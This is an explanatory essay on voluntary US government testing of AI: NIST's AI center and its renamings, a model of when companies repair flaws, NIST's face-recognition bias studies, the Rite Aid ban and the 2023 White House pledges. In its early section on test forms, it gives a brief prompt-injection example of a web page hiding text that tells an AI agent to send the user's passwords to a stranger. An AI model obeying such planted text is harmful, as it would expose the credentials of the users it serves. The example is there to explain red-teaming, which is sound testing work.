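# Voluntary government testing of AI systems: how well it works without enforcement

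## What voluntary government testing is and how to judge it

In voluntary government testing of AI, a public body examines an AI system that its developer could have withheld without legal penalty. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, does much of this work, partly through a small AI center within NIST. The center tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, for abilities that could help someone break into computers or make a biological or chemical weapon. Other NIST staff measure the accuracy of face recognition software and write guidance on bias. None of these testers has enforcement power, so they cannot compel a company to hand over a system, order changes to it, block its release or fine anyone.

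The tests take several forms. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A tester might hide text in a web page that tells an AI agent to send its user's passwords to a stranger, then ask the agent to summarize the page and watch what it does. Bias testing compares errors or decisions across groups of people. In an invented example, speakers from two regions read the same sentences to a dictation program, which gets 4 words in 100 wrong for one group and 11 for the other. The gap between the groups is the result that matters, even if the average error rate is low. Pre-deployment evaluation is defined more by its timing than by its method. A developer gives testers a model some weeks before its public release, and they might run it through hacking exercises and compare its score with the previous model's. They can also red-team the model or test it for bias during this period.

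### Why NIST measures and does not regulate

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Congress gave it its present name and a wider set of duties in 1988, according to Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. Its traditional work is making sure that a kilogram in one factory equals a kilogram in another. It does not regulate industries or force standards on them, according to IEEE's *NIST*. In December 2020, NIST described its purpose as "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through better measurement, so it exists partly to help the companies whose products it measures. NIST also coordinates federal work on technical standards but does not control the other agencies involved, according to *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on StandardsPortal.

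Congress added AI to NIST's duties in a January 2021 law, now 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1. NIST must support technical standards for trustworthy AI, including standards "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications. It must also develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The director may sign cooperative research agreements and set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. The section imposes requirements only on NIST and its director, not on companies. It authorizes $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, and lists no amount for later years.

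### The center's three names

The AI center has a weaker legal basis than NIST itself. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. No statute established it, and in 2026 FedScoop noted that it still lacked formal authorization from Congress. Because one administration had set it up on its own authority, the next could easily alter it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Britain also dropped the word "safety" that year, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety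 institute*.

Lutnick's statement gave CAISI six tasks. It was to help write guidelines and voluntary standards. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and coordinate with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. Its last task, an odd one for a testing body, was to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. NIST as a whole keeps its statutory duty on bias testing, but CAISI, the part of NIST with the closest access to frontier models, has no stated task on bias or discrimination.

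The center's third name came from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The next day NIST updated its main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

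The mission barely changed. The current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable change is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The agreements are still voluntary, and the mission still does not mention bias.

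### The case for a tester that cannot punish

People who want to keep testing voluntary mostly argue that it makes companies more candid. A company that shows a regulator an unfixed flaw has given it evidence against the company, so its lawyers will tell it to show as little as the law requires. The lawyers have less to worry about with a body that has no power to punish, so that body may get to see the unreleased model, the safeguards that failed and the company's worrying internal test results.

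A bill now in Congress would write this reasoning into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the center a basis in statute for the first time and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Information a company shared with the director would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the director could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activity.

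That last protection makes it safe for companies to share information by preventing anyone with enforcement powers from using it. The drafters plainly put candor ahead of enforcement. Read literally, the clause might even let a company report a known hazard to the center to keep a state regulator from relying on the disclosure. A court might well read it more narrowly, since a regulator could presumably still act on what it found independently.

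There is little evidence on whether the trade is worthwhile. The UK institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that it gets visibly more done than CAISI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found flaws that the companies did not publish. The UK body had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. If two testers without enforcement powers can differ that much, then lacking those powers is not enough to produce results, and money and people probably matter a great deal. Because neither body can punish companies, the comparison cannot settle whether a regulator would have seen less.

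The House committee supported the center but hesitated over its funding. Its members voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for the bill, which included $20 million a year for the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment.

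### What each legal basis can compel

A government test of an AI system can rest on a statute, an executive order, a research agreement or a condition of purchase. Of these, only a statute lets Congress reach every developer directly. It could require access to models, set fines and give an agency the power to stop a release. Congress chose not to include any of these provisions in Section 278h-1.

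Executive orders are directives from the president to officials in the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. The president can use one to have NIST offer a test, but not to make a company take it, unless he draws on a power over companies that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 therefore "encourages" developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Even inside the government, an order can take effect slowly. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order on "Super Intelligence", as Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

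A research agreement is a contract that a company can choose whether to sign. Once it signs, each side must do what the contract promises, which may mean access from the company and secrecy from the agency. CAISI's arrangements with AI companies are voluntary in this sense. What each side must do depends on the terms, which outsiders can seldom read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among private assessors, where developers mostly grant non-public access under one-off contracts and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

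Under a purchasing condition, a government agency can refuse to buy any AI system whose maker will not let it be tested. The maker can still sell to everyone else, so the condition can influence a maker only if it values the government's business, and it does nothing about a chatbot that no agency buys. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing requirements in procurement, with the strictest for uses such as health and defense.

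A pledge is less binding than any of these. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the text mentions no repercussions for a company that breaks it. The companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

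### Five questions for any testing scheme

A testing scheme's legal basis determines what happens to a company that refuses, but not whether the test was good or whether anyone acted on the results. Five questions cover most of those two issues, and they also apply to compulsory schemes.

1. Who takes part? When testing is optional, the companies with the worst systems have the best reason to stay away, so a good record among the volunteers is weak evidence about everyone else. Open-weight models are a partial exception. Anyone can download and run them, so testers do not need the developer's cooperation. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

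2. What access do the testers get? A tester who can only type questions into the public product sees what any customer sees. One with deeper access can examine the model with its safeguards switched off, read training records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible, which is worth remembering whenever a company announces that an outside body has tested its model.

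3. Does the test measure the harm? A model may score well on a multiple-choice biology exam and still be of little use to a would-be poisoner, or the reverse. A bias test on clean studio recordings may miss the errors that callers meet on bad phone lines. Results also go out of date. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

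4. Who learns the result? It may be the developer alone, or the developer and some officials, or also buyers and the public. Under H.R. 9363 the center's director could publish an evaluation but would not have to. Secrecy has good reasons behind it when the finding amounts to a recipe for an attack. It also makes it easy to soften or bury a bad result, and politics can close the channel altogether: Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

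5. What changes afterwards? The company may fix the flaw, delay the release, add a warning or do nothing. This is the hardest of the five to answer, because a fix that follows a test need not have come from the test. The company's own engineers may have had it on their list already. Good evidence would be a dated finding, a matching repair, and some sign that the company had not planned the repair before. Few schemes leave records like that.

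### When a company repairs a flaw

The fifth question needs some account of why a company with no legal duty to fix anything would do so. A simple one comes from treating repair as a purchase. Let C be the cost of repairing a flaw, L the loss to the company if the flaw causes trouble, and p the chance that it does. A company that cares only about money repairs the flaw when

C < p × L

As an invented example, a flaw costs $2 million to repair (C) and could cause a loss of $10 million (L). If the company puts the chance of that loss (p) at 10%, the expected loss is $1 million and the company leaves the flaw in place. Then testers publish what they found, customers ask questions, lawyers take an interest, and p rises to 50%. The expected loss is now $5 million, so the company pays for the repair without being ordered to. Repair becomes worthwhile when p exceeds C/L, which is 20% here.

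The table works through some other levers on the same flaw. All the figures are invented.

| What happens | C | p | L | p × L | Repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company knows of the flaw | $2m | 10% | $10m | $1m | No |
| Testers publish the finding | $2m | 50% | $10m | $5m | Yes |
| A $15m fine applies if the flaw does harm | $2m | 10% | $25m | $2.5m | Yes |
| Injured users can recover a further $12m | $2m | 10% | $22m | $2.2m | Yes |
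| A government buyer tests before it signs | $2m | 40% | $10m | $4m | Yes |
| Testers hand over a diagnosis that makes repair cheaper | $0.8m | 10% | $10m | $1m | Yes |

Publicity mostly raises p, though it can also raise L by damaging a company's name. When a report discloses a security flaw, attackers can read it as well as customers, so part of the rise in p is a real increase in danger to users. Testers therefore have a reason to tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw. A fine raises L. If an agency can fine a company merely for leaving a known flaw in place, p rises too, because the company can incur a loss without an accident. A purchasing rule can raise both, because the buyer's test makes discovery likely and the lost contract adds to the loss.

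The effect in the last row of the table doesn't depend on pressure. Testers who find and explain the cause of a flaw have done part of the repair, so a company that wouldn't fix the flaw for $2 million may fix it for $800,000. They may also correct the company's guess about p. I expect voluntary testing to work best on flaws like these, which are cheap to fix once somebody has found them.

Liability changes L by making the company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people, and it gives NIST's voluntary documents some force. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that courts have long accepted industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, so a company that ignored NIST's risk framework could have that held against it in a negligence case. In Texas, a developer that complies with the framework, or a comparable one, gains a defense under the state's AI law. In October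 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would go further by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A legal defense can also weaken a company's reason to repair a flaw. If the same flaw costs $2 million to repair and p is 30%, the expected loss is $3 million and repair pays. If following a framework halves what the company stands to lose, the expected loss drops to $1.5 million and repair no longer pays, though the flaw is just as dangerous. Knowing about a flaw, however, can increase what a company stands to lose. Following industry standards generally helps a company against punitive damages, but Fryc cites a 2008 Tennessee case, *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, as an exception because the manufacturer had followed them but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor remedied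 it. By that logic, a government test report could raise a company's L on the day it arrives, which would strengthen the company's reason to fix the flaw but also its reason to decline the test in the first place.

The model predicts what a company will do, which can be far from what is best for everyone. If the flaw in the example would cost the company $10 million and its users $100 million, the company counts only its own $10 million. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so L is capped even when a catastrophe does far more harm. The company has to guess p, often for a kind of accident that has never happened, and it has an interest in guessing low. When a flaw has no known repair, C is the cost of holding back the product while competitors sell theirs.

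It also leaves out people's motives. Engineers fix problems because they are embarrassed by them or do not want anyone hurt. Executives may agree to a fix because the department asking for it also decides on export controls. That threat belongs in L, but no outsider could quantify it.

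## NIST's tests of bias in face recognition

NIST has published the error rates of face recognition software by demographic group since 2017. This is its longest-running test of bias in AI. A developer sends NIST a copy of its algorithm and may send a new one every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). NIST tests each copy free of charge on government photographs that the developer never sees, and publishes the scores under the developer's name. The program, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

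Developers enter NIST's tests voluntarily and agree to let NIST publish their scores. The scores are not a certification, so face recognition is a good case for studying what publicity can do by itself.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. It compares two lists to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the system's owner has set. One-to-one matching compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveler with a passport. One-to-many matching searches for one face in a gallery, perhaps of millions of mugshots, to find out who the person might be.

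A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical program that produces more false positives for group B than for group A.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected, per 1,000 | Pairs of strangers matched in group A, per million | Pairs of strangers matched in group B, per million |
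|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 70 | 30 | 1 | 10 |

At a threshold of 60, two strangers from group B are ten times as likely to match as two strangers from group A. The owner could raise the threshold to 70 to bring group B's rate down to group A's rate at 60, but the program would then wrongly turn away three times as many people. Most systems apply one threshold to everybody because they usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

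Even 100 false matches per million pairs may sound harmless, and for unlocking a phone it may be. A gallery search, however, typically makes one comparison for every face in the gallery. If the gallery holds N people and a single comparison has a false match rate of FMR, then a search for someone who is not in the gallery turns up at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR

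The approximation works while N × FMR is small. In *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) applies it to a casino that keeps photos of 500 known cheats in its gallery and uses software with a false match rate of one in a million. An honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches.

NIST also works through an example in which the groups differ. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has about a 20% chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

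### The December 2019 study

NIST's largest published study of these differences came out in December 2019 as NISTIR 8280. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. All the algorithms were voluntary submissions, most from companies and the rest from a few universities. The photographs came from four government collections: American mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travelers entering the United States. Only the mugshot records included race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries that have seen little long-distance immigration.

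False positive rates often differed across demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by factors of less than 3. In the immigration portraits, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false positives and people born in Eastern Europe had the fewest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one matching. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

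Some algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern and had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This suggests that the photographs developers train on may explain the difference, though Grother and colleagues did not test causes.

The false negatives are harder to summarize because the pattern differed between the sets of photographs. Black people had the fewest in the mugshots, though this may only reflect how much time had passed between their photographs. In the lower-quality border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false negatives than others. A traveler whom a gate fails to recognize can usually try again.

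Several developers had submitted one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks, and NEC's algorithm was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. One-to-many software has an advantage over one-to-one software, which compares only two photographs, because it can use the other faces in the gallery to check whether a high score is unusual and adjust accordingly.

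The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, responded to the study with a paper that cited a think tank report titled "The Critics Were Wrong", which said the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist". As a claim about differences between groups, this fits the data for the one-to-many algorithms that NIST named, but not for most of the algorithms it tested. Buyers who wanted one of the good algorithms had to know to ask for it.

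NIST also complained about the critics, because much of the public argument rested on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph but does not identify anyone. Grother and colleagues asked people reporting on bias to specify which kind of software and which kind of error they meant, since most reports covered only false negatives. NIST's own measurements showed that false positives were the larger problem.

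### Results in 2025 and 2026

Grother reported in June 2026 that most one-to-one algorithms that developers submit still have false match rates that depend on demographics. His example is an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in 2023. At one fixed threshold, it wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

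Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed Innovatrics among the most accurate developers in NIST's March 2026 results, which covered more than 350 algorithms. Innovatrics's newer algorithms may have smaller gaps than its 2023 one, but a high accuracy ranking does not guarantee that.

For one-to-many matching, NIST now uses a gallery of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery produces a false match, then applies the same threshold to everyone else. In the most extreme example NIST highlights, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly two in five searches. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

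Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances of a false match. Dividing each rate by the size of the group, as NIST does to compare algorithms, reduces the gap to about 60-fold. NIST warns that its figures would not apply to a gallery with a different mix of people. They are useful for comparing algorithms and for showing how poor an algorithm a buyer could choose.

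### Did publication improve the products?

Buyers can look up much of this in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which gives each one-to-one algorithm's false match rates for the best-off and worst-off groups and the ratio between them. The vendor Idemia announced that its algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was still advertising its NIST results in August 2026, this time for top performance in one-to-many search. NIST reports that some developers have addressed demographic differences since 2019.

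It is harder to show that publication was the cause. Idemia's one-to-many algorithm already had no detectable gap in the 2019 study, and the company had already publicly described how it achieved this. NIST had also been sending demographic results to developers of one-to-one algorithms since 2017, hoping they would fix the gaps. In 2019, Grother and colleagues could say only that this "may have happened in some cases". They thought developers entered the tests mainly to reduce false negatives overall, and planned to report results in a way that would push developers toward equal false positive rates.

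NIST's records are better than most for determining whether bad test results lead developers to reduce bias, because each submission has a date and a score. A researcher could track the gap in one developer's error rates between demographic groups from version to version and see whether it shrank after a bad result. But the researcher couldn't tell from the scores whether the company's engineers had planned the fix anyway.

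The repair model may explain why progress has been uneven. Publishing a gap in accuracy between groups costs a developer money only if buyers care about the gap, and many have little reason to. A store wants to catch shoplifters, and an airline wants to board passengers quickly. People the software wrongly matches usually didn't choose it and may never learn which company made it.

Developers can also choose not to submit their algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*, the vendor Rank One pointed out that several prominent competitors had not submitted one-to-one algorithms for three years or more, and it told buyers to avoid them. Rank One stood to gain from that advice, but it is sensible to a point, because nobody outside those companies has a recent NIST score to judge them by. The weakest vendors have the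 most reason to skip optional tests, so NIST's figures may make the market look better than it is.

Even a vendor that takes part may sell something different from what it submitted. The 2019 algorithms were prototypes and not necessarily available as finished products. Grother also lists the risk that an agency will keep using an old version for years after the vendor has improved it, and he advises buyers to write regular upgrades into their contracts.

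### Wrongful arrests and police searches

Better algorithms protect people only if the organizations that use them choose them well and handle the results carefully. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, both Black men, after face recognition searches misidentified them. National news outlets had covered both cases by 2021, and Grother used them in his 2026 presentation as examples of what can go wrong.

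The differences in false positives that NIST measures are almost irrelevant to police searches as traditionally run, because investigators set no threshold for similarity. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 8 or 50, however weak the resemblance. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every face on the list belongs to the wrong person, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the list.

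People are not very good at comparing unfamiliar faces. Software is far better, according to Grother, especially when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at a demographic group that is new to them. The reviewer's task is also harder than ordinary comparison, because the software has already searched perhaps millions of photographs for the strangers who look most like the suspect. Investigators are supposed to treat a candidate as a lead and check it against other evidence. An arrest based on resemblance alone skips that check, which is the main safeguard.

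Racial disparities can still arise from the makeup of the gallery. If police have arrested one group more often, its members make up more of the mugshot collection and have more chances of being listed as the wrong candidate. This follows from NIST's arithmetic, in which the makeup of the gallery and the choice of whom to search for both affect who suffers the errors. A developer cannot fix either one, because neither is a property of the algorithm.

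Police photographs also differ from NIST's, since the 2019 study used no images from surveillance video or the internet. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press have since faulted NIST for testing on images that are too clean. NIST concedes that it does not have photographs with every kind of defect, but replies that the large differences in false positives it found appear even in good portraits. Poor photographs may widen or narrow these differences, depending on the algorithm.

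This is a fair answer to the charge that NIST hid the bias by using good photographs, but it is less useful to a police department that wants to know how often its own system will be wrong. Grother's presentation shows that very small, low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between different people, which suggests that blurry camera footage could lead to false matches. NIST has also added a test of faces in video, so its tests may be getting closer to the conditions of police work.

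The two arrests cannot show how common such mistakes are, which would require the number of searches, the number of arrests that followed and the number of those arrests that were mistaken. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) found that the Justice Department has no comprehensive data on how accurate face recognition is when law enforcement uses it in practice.

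### What federal reviewers found

The commission is a bipartisan body that investigates discrimination and advises the president and Congress, but it cannot order changes. It examined how the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development used face recognition. No federal law expressly authorized or limited that use, and as of July 2024 the government had no standard policy on it. Justice and Homeland Security had adopted interim policies, and broader rules covered federal agencies' own AI. The housing department did not track face recognition, even though its grants were helping public housing agencies install it.

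The commission's majority said NIST's testing was voluntary and confined to the laboratory, and concluded that NIST could not say how systems in use around the country performed. The commission still cited NIST's Grother heavily, according to Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights*. NIST itself had told system owners in 2019 to measure how their own algorithm performed on their own images.

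The commissioners found a better approach to testing at Homeland Security's Maryland Test Facility. Staff there test the whole system, including the camera, under the conditions in which an agency plans to use it. No other agency was known to do this. The majority wanted Congress to have NIST write a testing protocol that any agency could use on a system already in use. Under the majority's proposals, agencies and other bodies that use federal grants for face recognition would also have to provide verified results by demographic group, from NIST or a similar test, and people harmed by the technology would have a legal way to seek redress.

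Rochelle Garza, chair of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, went further, saying in a statement that agencies should fix any disparity promptly or suspend use of the software until they had. Such a rule would attach a consequence to NIST's measurements without giving NIST new power, because it would bind the agencies that use the software. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap is too large, and in 2019 Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified this for any use of biometrics.

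At least 18 federal agencies use face recognition, according to Criminal Legal News' *Federal Facial Recognition Technology Fails Again*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found the same number in a 2021 survey of 24 agencies. In 2023 it reported that seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had begun using face recognition services without first requiring staff to be trained in the technology. This is worrying because so much depends on the person reviewing the candidate matches.

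### The Rite Aid ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce consumer protection law, a power that NIST lacks. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color, according to the FTC (2023).

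The FTC's charges against Rite Aid describe a system that was likely to fail whatever algorithm it used. Rite Aid filled its gallery with low-quality images, often from security cameras (Bloomberg Law, *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse*, 2023). Employees acted on the system's alerts, which included thousands of false positives (Zahn, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*, 2023). According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy organization, the company had not assessed the technology's accuracy or bias and used it disproportionately in neighborhoods where white people were not the largest group (*FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, 2023).

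Almost no one who walks into a drugstore is on its list of suspected shoplifters, so almost every search could produce a false positive, as in Grother's casino example. NIST now uses Rite Aid as its example of false positives in real use. Even if the algorithm had scored well in NIST's tests, Rite Aid would still have needed better photographs in its gallery and training for its employees.

The FTC was able to act against Rite Aid over its use of face recognition without a law specific to the technology. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and on an earlier settlement that it said Rite Aid had broken, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Rite Aid must set up a monitoring program if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes. NIST's public results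 probably make similar cases easier to bring, because a company can no longer plausibly say that nobody knew false positives might be more common for some groups.

But enforcement was slow. Rite Aid used the system from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, so the ban came more than three years after the company stopped using it. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them. The order applied only to Rite Aid, and the FTC could not have issued a similar one to the police departments that arrested Williams and Parks, because its authority covers businesses, not government agencies.

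## The 2023 White House pledges and Executive Order 14110

In 2023 the Biden administration asked the makers of chatbots and image generators to pledge to test their own systems, because they had no federal test comparable to the one face recognition companies could enter. Three months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the pledges in place.

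### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges on July 21, 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight pledges. In the first, the companies promised to red-team major new models, using their own staff and independent experts. The testers were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical equipment or copy itself, and to look for "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". In the second, the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information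 with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

The pledge on bias research is weaker than its title. The companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but their list of planned actions covers trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children, and leaves out bias. A company could do everything on that list without checking whether its chatbot treats people differently by race. A separate pledge on public reporting calls for some discussion of fairness and bias.

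The July pledges applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Taken literally, they let a company one step behind the leader release model after model without having to test any of them. For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own best model. This covered companies behind the leader, but a cheaper, weaker model still falls outside the pledge even if far more people use it. Under the September version, testers also needed to consider each listed risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

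Neither version set out what should happen after a bad result. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the pledges did not specify how red-teaming should inform the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would see the final model or an earlier one. A company could get a bad test result, release the model unchanged and still comply with the pledges.

The pledges carried no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. The administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, described them as "a bridge to where we need to go", according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Paul Scharre of the think tank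 CNAS welcomed them on condition that binding rules followed (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)).

If a company advertised a promise and then broke it, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it under the law it applied to Rite Aid. The case would be hard to win if the promise were worded as loosely as "work toward information sharing."

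### How the companies scored

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledges' own wording. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes. The researchers counted evidence up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363. The four researchers settled the rest by discussion.

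The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Pledge | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
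| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies documented internal tests, eight external tests, and two covered every listed risk |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, but only two showed that they shared non-public information with government |
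| Research on societal risks | 55% | No question asked specifically about bias research |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, and five reported safety evaluations |
| Watermarking of AI-made content | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The table gives two averages for weight security because the paper contains two scores for Palantir, zero in its text and 100% in its detailed results. Weight security was the weakest area under both averages.

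The red-teaming results are the best evidence of whether the pledges changed anything. White House officials conceded in 2023 that some companies were already doing some of what they promised. KTVZ reported that most already red-teamed their models internally, and that the new commitment was for all of them to let outside experts test models before release. By the end of 2024, six of the seven original signatories had documented internal red-teaming, but only four had documented external red-teaming.

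Companies also did best where disclosure helped sales. All of them described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only seven reported on societal risks such as bias, roughly as the repair model predicts.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed separate memoranda that gave the AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. All 16 companies had joined the institute's consortium, a much larger discussion group, but the researchers found no evidence that they shared non-public information with the government through it. The general pledge led to no publicly known information sharing until a company signed a specific agreement.

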